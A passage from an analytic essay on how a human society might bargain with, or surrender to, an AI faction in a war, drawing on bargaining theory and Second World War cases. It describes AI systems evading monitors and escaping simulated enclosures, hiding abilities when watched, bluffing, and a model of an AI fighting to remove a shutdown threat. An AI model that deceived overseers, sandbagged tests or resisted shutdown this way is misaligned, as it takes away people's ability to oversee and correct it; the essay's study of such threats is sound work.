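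The part of Goldstein's case that rests on poor measurement has become stronger. METR rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take humans. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best systems would reach about 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too cautious. The 12-hour figure was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had too few long tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI systems need for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

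The rate of AI improvement is better known than the current level of ability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more allowance for errors in the human times. The estimated doubling time for task lengths changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the lengths themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If military abilities behaved similarly, a society could have a good idea of how fast its enemy was improving, which would help it decide whether to wait. It could still have a poor idea of how strong the enemy already was, and so of its chance of victory.

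Even a perfect score on software tasks wouldn't tell us a faction's chance of winning a war. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a true scale, on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. Abilities are also uneven, so a faction might break into a power company easily but misjudge the public's reaction. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful, though the same kinds of model were improving fast at coding.

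Even better access can leave an observer uncertain. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, and got much more cooperation from the company than an army would get from an enemy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the estimate as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

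A society might have one advantage that Goldstein doesn't mention. It might hold copies of the models that the faction developed from and could practise against them, which no country can do with an enemy's army. The practice would be less useful if the faction had improved itself since.

*Unfamiliar forms of attack.* Goldstein expects a war over networks and information more than territory, in which AI systems make decisions far faster than people and biological and chemical weapons may not harm them. The incidents of 2026 support this only modestly. The agents in AISI's test surprised their operators, but they did so by hacking, which human defenders have dealt with for decades. It is less clear what thousands of coordinated agents could do to a water supply, or how much a human strike on a data centre would damage a faction with copies elsewhere.

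*Opaque systems.* Developers don't write an AI system's strategies by hand, so they have limited insight into how it will pursue a goal. They have gained some insight from the reasoning that many models write out before they act. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

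According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), one model solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best. The report adds that, in the weakest of several simulated enclosures, another model escaped without setting off the monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the many runs in which the model refused to try, and testers had switched off its safeguards. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Human defenders could therefore still learn something from monitoring, but they would probably enter a war knowing less about their enemy's plans than they could have learned from similar systems a year or two earlier.

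Goldstein suggests that humans and AI systems could reach different forecasts from the same data because they reason differently. There is little evidence for this. METR's models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but this may only mean that they had weaker judgement. Today's models also learn from human writing, including a great deal of military history, so they might well share human assumptions about war.

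Goldstein's point about human overconfidence has more support. People who think of AI systems as tools may not see them as enemies to bargain with, and may treat their own victory as certain. Even Cotra, who follows AI progress professionally, underestimated it. After a few months of defeats, though, the same public might start to think that AI can do anything. That error wouldn't prolong the war, but it could lead people to accept a needlessly bad settlement.

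*Bluffing.* Both sides in a war have reasons to exaggerate their strength, and Goldstein argues that a bluff works better when nobody knows much to begin with. AI systems may also be able to understate their strength. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. If a faction's members had hidden their abilities this way in tests before the war, human estimates of their strength would start out too low. Battles don't fully correct such estimates, because even though a weak side can't fake a victory, a strong side can hold back. If a faction knows the society's rule for when to concede, it might also tailor its bluffs to that rule.

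### Evidence that is hard to fake

A faction that wants a surrender gains by looking stronger than it is, so its threats, its videos of captured sites and the messages it allows people to intercept are weak evidence of its power. So are any figures that reach the general staff through a network the faction may have entered. In the country of forty million people, the AI systems run the northern grid, so control-room readings of the grid's condition prove very little. Engineers who visit the substations and report in person take longer but are much harder to fool.

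The most reliable facts are probably those about the society itself, such as how much fuel and clean water it has and how many trained repair crews. If the crews need nine days to restore a substation and the AI systems disable another every four, the society will run out of working substations. It can also test its leverage by cutting one of the cables its army is threatening to cut and seeing whether attacks slow down. If they continue at the same rate for weeks, the threat was weaker than the government thought. A few days wouldn't be enough to tell, because the faction could draw on reserves to appear unharmed.

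Some battles are much more informative than others. In the worked example, each defeat halved the odds that the faction was weak. Suppose instead that the humans chose a battle that they would win 90% of the time against a weak faction and 10% of the time against a strong one. A single defeat would cut the odds that the faction was weak from 9:1 to 1:1, a slightly larger drop than three defeats in the worked example would cause. The staff should write down these probabilities before the battle, because after a defeat they could easily decide that it was never winnable.

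A society could do some of this assessment before any war. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa point out in a 2026 working paper that states can spend resources to learn about their own military capabilities and readiness for conflict. A society worried about AI might practise running hospitals without the grid, or find out how long it takes to cut power to a large data centre.

Weisiger's findings suggest that results that worsen over several months of a war should count for more than one terrible week. Ramsay also found no clear sign that a single shocking battle makes a war more likely to end. Heavy losses by the other side are a less useful guide than in a war between states. In Slantchev's model, a side shows its strength partly by its willingness to bear burdens of fighting that a weaker side couldn't. Losing a thousand copies of a program may do a faction almost no harm, so its willingness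 to lose them is weak evidence of its strength.

A faction that really is strong has its own reason to supply better evidence of its strength. Slantchev finds that uncertainty hurts strong states, because they have to fight damaging battles to prove strength they could otherwise have shown, and expects them to favour openness while weaker states resist it. A government could ask for a demonstration, perhaps by naming a substation that serves no one, choosing the hour at the last minute, and challenging the faction to shut the substation down and restart it. A success would be hard to fake, though it would show only that the faction could reach that kind of target. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since the faction might be weak or might just want to keep its methods secret.

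## Whether the stronger side will keep its terms

A faction that proves it could win the war also shows that it could start another one. The government of the country of forty million people might accept that the AI systems intend to restore power and water, and still expect them to cut both off again once the army has left the cable sites. The calculations so far have assumed that the faction keeps its terms. Without that assumption, some, and sometimes all, of the settlements that looked better than fighting no longer do.

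### Why a deal can fail when both sides want it

Fearon compares enemies to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. They could agree to leave each other alone if there were a sheriff to enforce it, but without one, neither can rely on the other's promise. Expecting to meet many more times doesn't solve this, because a dead man can't retaliate. Countries have no sheriff above them, and a society and an AI faction wouldn't have one either. Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a settlement that both sides prefer to war fails because one side can't trust the other to keep it later.

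Surrender makes it harder to hold the stronger side to its terms. While both sides are armed, each can answer a broken promise by going back to war. A society that has disbanded its army and handed over the cable sites no longer has that option and can only protest.

Commitment problems can arise without bad faith. In Fearon's account, the two sides may understand each other perfectly and both dislike war, but one will later be stronger and able to get more than it agreed to accept. Before 1914, Austria and Germany feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in return for peace, but Fearon thinks the promise wasn't worth proposing, because everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have no reason to keep it.

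Powell turns this into a limit on what a rising power can credibly promise. It will never settle later for less than it could get by fighting then, so it can promise only the rest. In the earlier example, where the humans have a 0.1 chance of winning and war destroys 30% of the stakes, that leaves 0.37 for the humans, who need at least 0.07. The table applies Powell's rule to a later date, using made-up figures for how the humans' position might have changed.

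| The humans' later position | Chance of winning | Fraction that war would destroy | Most the faction can credibly promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as today | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Unable to win, but able to do as much damage | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Unable to win, and able to do little damage | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Disarmed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A society that could no longer win might still get a promise worth having, because the faction would lose 30% of what it hoped to keep if it fought another war. In the third row, the faction can't credibly promise even 0.07, so a society that cares mainly about the long run does better to fight now. Once the society had disarmed completely, the faction would keep its word only if it had its own reason to. For a society this weak, being able to do damage is worth more than the remaining chance of winning.

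Powell also calculates how far a side's chances of winning must fall before it prefers to fight at once. If both sides are patient, the declining side can propose the terms, and war stays equally destructive, the fall must exceed d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stakes that war destroys. If war destroys 30% of the stakes, that is 43 percentage points. A society with a 10% chance of winning can lose at most 10 points, so fear of decline is a better reason for humans to fight early, while they are strong, than to fight on when they are nearly beaten. This is less reassuring if the faction dictates the terms, because it could then offer nothing to a society with no chance of winning.

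### How much trust a deal needs

Suppose the faction keeps its terms with probability h, and the society gets nothing if it breaks them. A promised share of x is then worth hx. The best offer in the example is 0.37, and the society needs 0.07, so it should accept only if

h ≥ 0.07/0.37 ≈ 0.19.

If the faction is less likely than that to keep its word, no acceptable deal exists. The society needs more trust in the faction to accept a worse offer. It should accept a share of 0.22 only if h is at least 0.32, and a share of 0.10 only if h is at least 0.70.

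The stronger a society is, the more it needs to trust the AI faction before conceding, because it gives up more by not fighting. With a 0.3 chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.21 and the best offer is 0.51, so the chance h that the faction keeps its terms must be at least 0.41. This threshold falls as the society weakens, so a nearly beaten society can reasonably accept a promise that it should have refused when it was stronger.

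These thresholds treat h, the chance that the faction keeps its promise, as fixed, but that chance surely depends on what the faction promised. A faction that plans to cheat can offer anything, since it won't have to deliver. An honest faction would offer at most 0.37, so an offer of 0.60 should make the government suspicious. A smaller promise can also be worth more than a larger one. If the faction would keep a promise of 0.10 nine times in ten but a promise of 0.37 only one time in five, the first is worth 0.09 to the humans and the second 0.074.

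If the society keeps some means of fighting, a broken promise may not leave it with nothing. Suppose it could go back to war with a 5% chance of winning, which would be worth 0.035. The lowest acceptable h for the best offer then falls from 0.19 to about 0.10. But a broken promise can also leave people worse off than the outcome this model counts as nothing, since some victors have killed those who surrendered, as the next section describes.

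### What distrust has done to past wars

Most wars between states are short, with a median length of about four months, but the 10% that were both long and intense caused 86% of all battle deaths over two centuries. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger argues that commitment problems drove these wars. A country that fears its own decline won't settle until it has removed the threat, which usually takes a very large victory.

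Such fears cannot be measured directly across 103 wars, so Weisiger measures how much the two sides' relative strength changed in the ten years before each war. This assumes that leaders expect recent trends to continue or, after a temporary collapse, to reverse. After small shifts, the statistical model predicts a median war length of less than two months, and only about 6% of wars last more than a year. After large shifts, the median is about half a year, and more than a third last over a year. About 10% of the wars that follow large shifts kill more than 100,000 soldiers, compared with well under 1% of the others.

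How these wars end matters more to a society that hopes to negotiate. The predicted chance that a war ends in conquest, with one side unable to keep resisting, rises from just over 5% after a small shift to more than 50% after a large one. If a war with an AI faction followed the same pattern, the faction's rapid growth beforehand would be a bad sign for a settlement.

The measure is rough. It misses Britain's fear of Russia before the Crimean War and gives a high score to the war between Vietnam and Cambodia, where Weisiger finds no clear evidence that either side feared decline. The link with longer and deadlier wars is statistically reliable only after Weisiger allows for other influences, such as terrain. The data cover how long enemies fought, so they can show that distrust prolongs wars but not how often victors break their promises.

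Weisiger describes another form of distrust, in which leaders decide that the enemy is aggressive by nature and would break any agreement, so they demand unconditional surrender. This tends to happen when a country attacks out of fear and its target, which had no hostile plans, can't believe that fear was the motive. In the 1860s, Paraguay attacked Brazil and Argentina because it feared their growing strength. Weisiger finds that Paraguay was right about Argentina but wrong about Brazil, and Brazil was the one that refused to negotiate. The war killed over half of Paraguay's people.

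An AI faction might strike first because it expected humans to shut it down. If people had never planned a shutdown, they might think the faction was lying about its reason and reject terms it would have kept. The faction could misjudge humans too, and insist on disarmament when a smaller concession would have made it safe.

### Czechoslovakia and Finland

In September 1938, Germany, Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich that Czechoslovakia should give Germany the Sudetenland, its largely German-speaking border regions. Czechoslovakia had no seat at the talks but gave way without fighting, losing its mountain frontier and the fortifications there. Hitler said he had no more territorial demands in Europe, and Britain and France offered to guarantee the new borders. Less than six months later, Slovakia broke away under German pressure. German troops then occupied the Czech lands, and Britain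 and France did not fight to defend them.

In late 1939, Stalin demanded islands and land from Finland to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because, as Fearon recounts, the Finns expected him to use these gains to press for more. The Soviet Union attacked that November. Finland held out for over three months and then gave up about a tenth of its territory, more than Stalin had originally demanded. In 1941 it went back to war alongside Germany, and in September 1944 it conceded again, giving up more land, leasing a military base near Helsinki to the Soviet Union, and agreeing to pay reparations and drive out the German troops in the north. Finland deferred to Moscow in foreign policy for decades, but the Soviet Union never occupied it, and it kept its elected government.

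What each country gave up may explain part of the difference. Powell names Czechoslovakia as a case of bargaining over a source of military power, where one concession makes the next harder to refuse. Without its fortifications, the country was much easier to invade. But Finland also lost its main defensive line in 1940, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Finland had also shown how many soldiers the Soviet Union might lose in an occupation, since the winter of fighting had killed more than 100,000 of them. Fearon suggests that a small country may fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue, and gives Finland as an example. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let in Soviet bases without a fight in the autumn of 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer. Stalin's character can't explain why Finland fared better, because he faced all four countries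 at the same time. Finland's resistance might explain it, but so might the Soviet troops already stationed in the other three countries.

Other powers mattered too. In November 1940, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Hitler to let the Soviet Union settle matters with Finland, and Hitler refused. In 1944 the Finnish army had just stopped a major Soviet offensive, and Stalin needed the troops for the advance on Germany. Stalin also had most of what the Soviet Union had wanted from Finland in 1939, whereas Hitler still wanted the rest of Czechoslovakia after the Munich Agreement.

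These cases are too few to show which of these differences was decisive, but they fit the idea that a victor keeps its terms when it would lose much and gain little by breaking them. The victor can't be sure of the defeated side either, as Finland's return to war in 1941 shows. An AI faction would have reason to ask what a defeated army planned to do with the cable sites it had kept.

### Why an AI faction may be harder to trust

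Goldstein expects commitment problems to be unusually severe between humans and AI because AI systems could gain strength quickly. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems that work on their own successors might make each round of improvement faster than the last. A fast shift in power makes the problem worse because it leaves the declining side less time to find allies or reach an agreement with its rival.

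Sudden jumps are particularly dangerous, since a bargain that adjusts in small steps can keep up with gradual change. But Goldstein's evidence for jumps comes from test scores, and suddenly learning arithmetic doesn't double a model's chance of winning a war. A faction would still need power stations, chips and people or robots to repair them, which take longer to replace than software. For a society that is already losing, the important question is probably how soon the faction could protect itself from the damage that humans can still do. If it could lay new cables within a month, humans could rely for only about a month on a promise that depends on the old ones.

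Some agreements would themselves shift power, such as one that let the faction improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise there, because allowing even limited self-improvement would allow a limited shift in power.

Goldstein also worries about a shortage of focal points, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling for conspicuous lines that both sides can expect each other to respect. Rivers, coastlines and the distinction between soldiers and civilians have helped enemies limit their wars. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which two sides each choose limited or total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limited war is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to choose it too. A focal point can give a side that confidence.

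A war with AI would lack many of the limits that human enemies can agree to observe. The faction might have no civilians for humans to spare in return for the faction sparing theirs, no territory, and no cities except the human cities where its data centres stand. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica or publishing a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers.

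This seems a weaker objection to written terms than to unspoken limits on fighting. Schelling's lines are most useful when enemies can't talk, but a government negotiating with an AI faction is already talking to it. They could agree on a number, such as how many megawatts reach the northern half of the country each day, though the society would need meters that the faction couldn't alter. It would be harder to agree on what counts as interfering in an election or improving software.

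### What humans could get as AI needs them less

Mohseni models what happens to human bargaining power as AI becomes more capable. Take everything that an AI could produce with all resources and full human cooperation as 1. Without human help it would produce only θ, so θ measures its independence from people. If talks fail, humans can also impose a cost of γ on it. The AI's disagreement point is therefore θ − γ. A deal that gives humans a share x leaves the AI with 1 − x, and an AI that cares nothing for people will accept only if

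1 − x > θ − γ, or x < 1 − θ + γ.

Let x_h be the share that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI existed. A deal that good is possible only if x_h is below 1 − θ + γ. (To be sure that one exists, the share that keeps human workers and institutions functioning must be below that line too.)

AI may reduce x_h by making people's resources more productive. In the version Mohseni uses for calculations, people whose resources have become five times as productive need only a fifth of the total to be as well off as before, so x_h is 0.2. If the AI could produce 60% as much without humans and they could do damage worth 5%, it would accept any human share below 0.45, and people could be better off than before. If it could produce 90% as much without them, the limit would drop to 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 they need. If it could produce just as much without them, it would leave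 them as well off as before only if they could do damage worth more than 20% of everything it could produce.

Humans may not get a good deal even when one is possible, because bargaining protects them only from ending up worse off than if the talks failed. If failed talks would leave people with 20% of their welfare from before AI, they should accept a deal that leaves them with 25%, and 25% is all they would have even if the AI kept every promise.

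Mohseni then adds a second period, in which the AI may have become stronger and more independent. Humans can stop that change after the first period, and they will if they expect the later bargain to leave them with less. Stopping can hurt both sides, since both could gain from continuing if the AI could commit now to what share each side gets later. But any such commitment has to bind an AI that may eventually outthink whoever enforces it. The two sides also bargain over its terms, so the terms reflect how strong each side is when they sign. For both reasons, Mohseni concludes that humans should get such commitments while they still have leverage.

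A losing society may already have lost the power to stop the AI from growing, but the timing argument still applies to whatever power it has left. A government that can threaten the cables this month should use the threat to get lasting safeguards, such as control over its own water supply, rather than a larger share of electricity that the faction could cut off later. This counts against waiting unless the government expects a specific event that could improve its position.

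Mohseni's assumption that AI will come to need people less could be wrong. If new kinds of work keep people useful, θ may never reach 1. An AI that cared somewhat about people might also leave them more than the formula allows.

### Reasons to expect the terms to hold

Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that an AI whose goals differ from ours would be more likely to negotiate than to fight, because war would leave both sides worse off than a settlement. He also argues that an AI which no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. An AI that controls a large economy could give people the food, housing and comfort they want with a small share of its resources, and if its goals are limited, it gains little by taking what they have.

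Mohseni accepts this for people who care only about what they consume. But many people also want the power to correct an AI that goes wrong, and an AI with its own goals would be reluctant to grant it. An AI with an open-ended goal would find a use for any land and energy it left to humans, however small their share.

Barnett's argument is more persuasive for a society that is losing a war than as a reason to build powerful AI quickly. Someone deciding whether to build it can compare a modest settlement with a world without such systems, but the country of forty million no longer has that choice. If the faction has limited goals, terms that give people an adequate life may last simply because the faction has nothing to gain by ending them.

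Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that humans and AI can trade repeatedly. An AI that expects to profit from next year's trade has a reason to keep this year's promise. Suppose that trade with humans is worth 2 a year to a faction, and that seizing their property would bring it 15 at once but end the trade. The faction does better to keep trading if it expects trade to last more than seven and a half years. If robots then take over most of the work and trade is worth only 0.5 a year, the faction would have to expect trade to last more than thirty years.

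Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which they say "may simply not need anything from humans". Mohseni similarly objects that the gains from trade disappear as the AI becomes independent. A society losing to a faction that still depends on human repair crews could include such rights in a settlement and expect them to help for a while, but the rights would do little to restrain a faction that could already run its own power stations.

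### Making a promise easier to keep

The two sides could make small concessions in stages. For example, the AI systems could restore power to one province and the government could hand over one substation, and either side could stop if the other cheated. Powell describes Fearon's earlier result that a rising power never has to fight as long as each concession shifts the balance of power only a little. In that result, however, the stronger side demands just enough at every step to leave the weaker side indifferent between accepting and fighting, so the stronger side gets all the benefit of avoiding a fight.

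Some concessions can't be small. Powell's example is a mountain pass, which shifts the balance of power abruptly when it changes hands, and the cable sites may be like that. A government should put them at the end of the schedule or leave them out. Any schedule is also weakest at its end, because after the last concession the faction has nothing more to wait for.

Keeping the cable sites as leverage would let the society punish a broken promise, but it would also give the faction a reason to attack them. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* describes an AI that values each period only 1% less than the one before and faces a 1% chance of shutdown in every period. It can expect rewards worth about 50 periods of normal operation if it submits, or 99 if it removes the threat, minus whatever it loses in the fight. It should therefore fight if it expects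 to lose less than about 49 periods' worth of rewards by doing so.

That model treats shutdown as random and assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If humans instead threaten shutdown only after a breach, the same AI faces no chance of shutdown while it keeps its terms. It would then expect 100 from submitting, slightly more than it would get even from a takeover that used no resources. So it is safer for humans to keep leverage when the faction believes they will use it only after a breach. The society also has to make its promise of restraint believable, perhaps by requiring several independent bodies to confirm a breach before any shutdown.

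The leverage must also belong to someone the faction can't replace. In Mohseni's model, if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A country whose engineers keep the faction running has little leverage if engineers in another country will do the same work, unless the two countries bargain together.

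*Outside guarantors.* A third party could promise to punish a breach, but Munich shows that such a promise is worth little when the guarantor doesn't want to fight. If the war involved most of humanity, the only strong outsiders might be other AI systems. A rival AI that wanted human labour could bid up its price, though by Mohseni's reasoning only while that labour was worth something. If the rival also enforced the terms, the society would depend on the rival's goodwill instead.

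The systems that made a promise may not be the ones running the faction five years later, because systems that keep more resources for themselves may spread faster. Suppose that systems which honour the terms leave 10% of their resources to humans. If monitors catch half of the cheats and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, cheats lose 15% on average and die out. If monitors catch only 30% of the cheats, the average loss is 9%, and cheats spread. When the monitors are AIs that belong to the faction, they catch a smaller share of cheats as cheating becomes more common. With the first set of figures, this decline would let cheats take over if they ever made up more than a third of the faction. Mohseni therefore recommends that the monitors come from outside it.

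A society can't easily change what the faction wants, but it can ask for terms that the faction would lose little by keeping. An AI faction may have no use for hospitals, farmland or village wells, so a promise to leave them alone could last even after humans had lost most of their leverage. The faction would be tempted to break a promise to hand over a fifth of each year's chips as soon as it could do so safely. If a society needs something that the faction also values, the society should try to get it before disarming. For example, two hundred generators and a year's fuel, delivered while the army still holds the cable sites, are worth more than a promise of cheap electricity for the next thirty years.

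## What surrender has saved and cost in past wars

Human victors have varied widely in how they treated people who surrendered. Denmark surrendered to Germany in 1940 with fewer than thirty deaths. Within two years the same German army had let about two million Soviet prisoners die, most of them from hunger, cold and disease. Past wars therefore suggest how much surrender can save and when it saves nothing, but they give no single figure.

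### How cruel a victor would have to be

Take the country of forty million people again, with its one-in-twenty chance of winning and two million expected deaths from fighting on. Let k be the share of the population that the AI systems would kill after a surrender. Conceding then costs 40k million lives. Fighting on costs 2 million, and if the country loses, the systems may still kill a share k of the 38 million survivors. The expected total is 2 + 0.95 × 38k, or 2 + 36.1k million. Conceding costs fewer lives when

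40k < 2 + 36.1k, or k < 0.51.

If the systems would treat a beaten country the same as one that gave up early, conceding saves lives unless they would kill more than about half the population. The threshold is much lower if fighting on would change how they behave. If a hard fight would persuade them to spare everyone afterwards, fighting kills 2 million people whoever wins, and conceding saves lives only if the systems would then kill fewer than 5% of the population. The calculation counts only deaths, so it leaves out how much people value staying free.

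### Germany, 1944–45

The military historian Rüdiger Overmans estimated 5.3 million German military deaths from a sample of personnel files covering 4,844 men who had died or gone missing. He also broke the total down by month, so readers can add up the deaths that followed any given date.

| If Germany had surrendered at the end of | Military deaths from then to May 1945 | Share of all German military deaths |
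|---|---|---|
| July 1944 | 2,355,000 | 44% |
| December 1944 | 1,407,000 | 26% |
| January 1945 | 956,000 | 18% |
| March 1945 | 376,000 | 7% |

In January 1945 alone about 452,000 German soldiers died, nearly as many as in 1939, 1940 and 1941 together. Römer (2006), reviewing a study of the German army's last year, writes that the army's losses between the summer of 1944 and the surrender exceeded those of the whole war up to then. This is consistent with Overmans's figures of 2.57 million deaths from July 1944 to May 1945 and 2.48 million before. Ian Kershaw's book *The End*, reviewed in The Irish Times' *Why did Germany fight on?*, puts 49% of the deaths in the last ten months. That matches Overmans only if the total includes men who died after May 1945, mostly in captivity.

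Civilian deaths are harder to date. Estimates of the number of Germans killed by Allied bombing during the war range from about 350,000 to 500,000, so The Irish Times's figure of more than 400,000 for the last ten months is probably a total for the whole war. Nearly three quarters of the bombs fell after June 1944, and 200,000 deaths seems a cautious guess for that period. The Irish Times also gives up to 500,000 civilian deaths from the Soviet invasion and occupation of eastern Germany. Adding these civilian deaths to the military deaths gives about three million as a rough upper limit on the German lives that a surrender in July 1944 could have saved.

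The true saving would have been smaller, because an earlier surrender would have sent more men into Soviet camps sooner. A West German commission found that 1.09 million (36%) of the 3.06 million Germans the Soviet Union captured died in captivity. Soviet records show far fewer deaths, about 380,000. Even at the commission's death rate, the Soviet Union would have had to take an extra 6.6 million prisoners, more than twice as many as it ever held, to cancel out the 2.36 million soldiers' lives saved. Some of the civilians in the east might have died anyway, since occupation and expulsion would probably have followed any surrender.

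An earlier peace would have saved many people who were not German. The National's review of Kershaw's *The End* mentions the Jews, slave labourers and prisoners of war held by Germany. The concentration camps held more than 700,000 people in January 1945, and at least a third of them died before the war ended. The Red Army lost about 800,000 men in 1945, counting the missing and captured.

Surrender could save so many Germans because none of the victors wanted to exterminate them. The Western Allies wanted to remove the Nazi government and disarm the country. The Soviet Union also wanted land, reparations and labour. Its soldiers raped and murdered on a large scale as they advanced, but the Soviet Union then ran its part of Germany as a state with a working population.

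### Japan, 1945

On 14 February 1945 Prince Konoe Fumimaro, a former prime minister, told Emperor Hirohito that defeat was inevitable. Hirohito wanted a military success before seeking peace. The army planned to make an American landing so bloody that the United States would offer better terms. Any losing government can make the same argument for a stubborn defence. Japan surrendered six months after Konoe's warning.

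In those months the fire-bombing of Tokyo killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people in one night, and nearly all of the roughly 18,000 to 20,000 defenders of Iwo Jima died. About 188,000 Japanese died on Okinawa, half of them civilians. The atomic bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. Together these events killed 400,000 to 520,000 people, a total that excludes the raids on dozens of other cities and the soldiers who starved in the Philippines and Burma. At least 110,000 of these deaths came after 22 June, when Hirohito told his chief ministers and commanders to look for a way out of the war. People under Japanese occupation were also dying. The historian Robert Newman thought that each further month of war after July would have killed more than 250,000 people, most of them Asian, though any such figure is very uncertain.

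Historians still disagree about why Japan surrendered in 1945. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, the Soviet Union declared war on the 8th, and the second bomb hit Nagasaki on the 9th. That day the six men who ran Japan's war split evenly over the terms of surrender. All of them wanted to keep the emperor, but three also insisted that Japan disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals and avoid or limit an occupation. Hirohito broke the tie. Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give most weight to the bombs. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more to the Soviet attack, which destroyed the government's hope that Moscow would help it negotiate. Kecskemeti wrote in *Strategic Surrender* that the bombs "caused no significant reorientation of attitudes". Michael Amrine, who reviewed the book in 1958 while writing his own on the decision to use the bomb, thought this overstated the case.

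The dispute bears on what makes a losing government stop fighting. Sullivan's *Mechanism for Strategic Coercion* contrasts two theories. Robert Pape holds that leaders give in when their military strategy can no longer work. Engelbrecht holds that they give in when the war begins to threaten something they value more than what they are fighting for. Japan's surrender in August 1945 fits both theories. The atomic bombs suggested that the United States might not need to land, which made Japan's plan for a bloody defence of the beaches pointless, and Hirohito had reason to fear for the throne.

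Kecskemeti thought that a better Allied policy might have brought the same surrender from Japan much earlier. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, wanted the Allies' declaration of 26 July to say that Japan could keep its monarchy, but President Truman left that out. Japan's ambassador in Moscow had urged his government that month to accept any terms that preserved the imperial house, but the foreign minister refused. Ayres, in *Concluding a War*, another 1958 review of Kecskemeti's book, notes that some Japanese leaders made moves towards surrender in July but failed because others weren't ready. A promise about the emperor would have helped the leaders who wanted peace, but it probably wouldn't have been enough without the shocks of August.

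After Japan surrendered, the United States wanted to make sure it could not attack again, and found it easiest to govern through the emperor and the existing ministries. The Americans killed few people and shipped in food. The Soviet Union wanted labour, and took about 600,000 of the Japanese soldiers who had surrendered to it in Manchuria to camps, where some 60,000 died.

### Denmark, 1940

German troops crossed into Denmark shortly after four in the morning on 9 April 1940, and the government surrendered about two hours later. Counts of the Danish dead range from 16 to 26.

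Germany occupied Denmark because it wanted airfields for its attack on Norway. Later it wanted Danish food and a quiet country it could hold with few troops. It left the king, parliament, courts and police in place, and Danes voted in a general election as late as March 1943. That August, after strikes and sabotage, Germany demanded the death penalty for saboteurs. The government refused and stopped governing. In October the Germans set out to deport Denmark's Jews, whom they had left alone until then. A German official, Georg Duckwitz, leaked the plan, and Danes helped more than 7,000 people escape by boat to Sweden. The Germans caught about 470 and sent them to the Theresienstadt camp, where about 50 died. About 99% of Danish Jews survived the war. The occupation killed roughly 3,000 Danes, fewer than one in a thousand.

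Denmark's quick surrender does not fully explain this. The Netherlands fought for only five days in May 1940, yet the Germans murdered about three quarters of its 140,000 Jews. Germany put its own officials in charge there, whereas Denmark had a working government whose help Germany wanted to keep. Danish Jews were also only a few kilometres by sea from neutral Sweden.

Denmark was also lucky that other countries kept fighting and freed it in 1945. Ayres says the same of France, whose surrender in 1940 amounted to total defeat until the Allies reversed it. If most of humanity surrendered to an AI faction, nobody would be left to free them.

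### Soviet prisoners and Srebrenica

By the end of 1941 the German army had captured about 3.35 million Soviet soldiers, and about 2 million of them had died by February 1942. Over the whole war, about 3.3 million of 5.7 million Soviet prisoners died, or 58%, compared with about 4% of the British and American soldiers whom Germany captured. Germany could keep prisoners alive, but in the Soviet Union it wanted land and grain, and before the invasion its officials had planned to take food that millions of people needed to survive. Guards starved prisoners in open fields through the autumn, and the army and SS shot Jews and political officers. After Germany failed to win quickly, it needed workers and kept more of its prisoners alive, though over a million more died.

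Leningrad could not have saved itself by surrendering. In September 1941 Hitler's headquarters ordered the army to reject any offer of surrender from the city, saying that Germany could not and should not feed and house the city's people. At least 800,000 civilians died in the siege.

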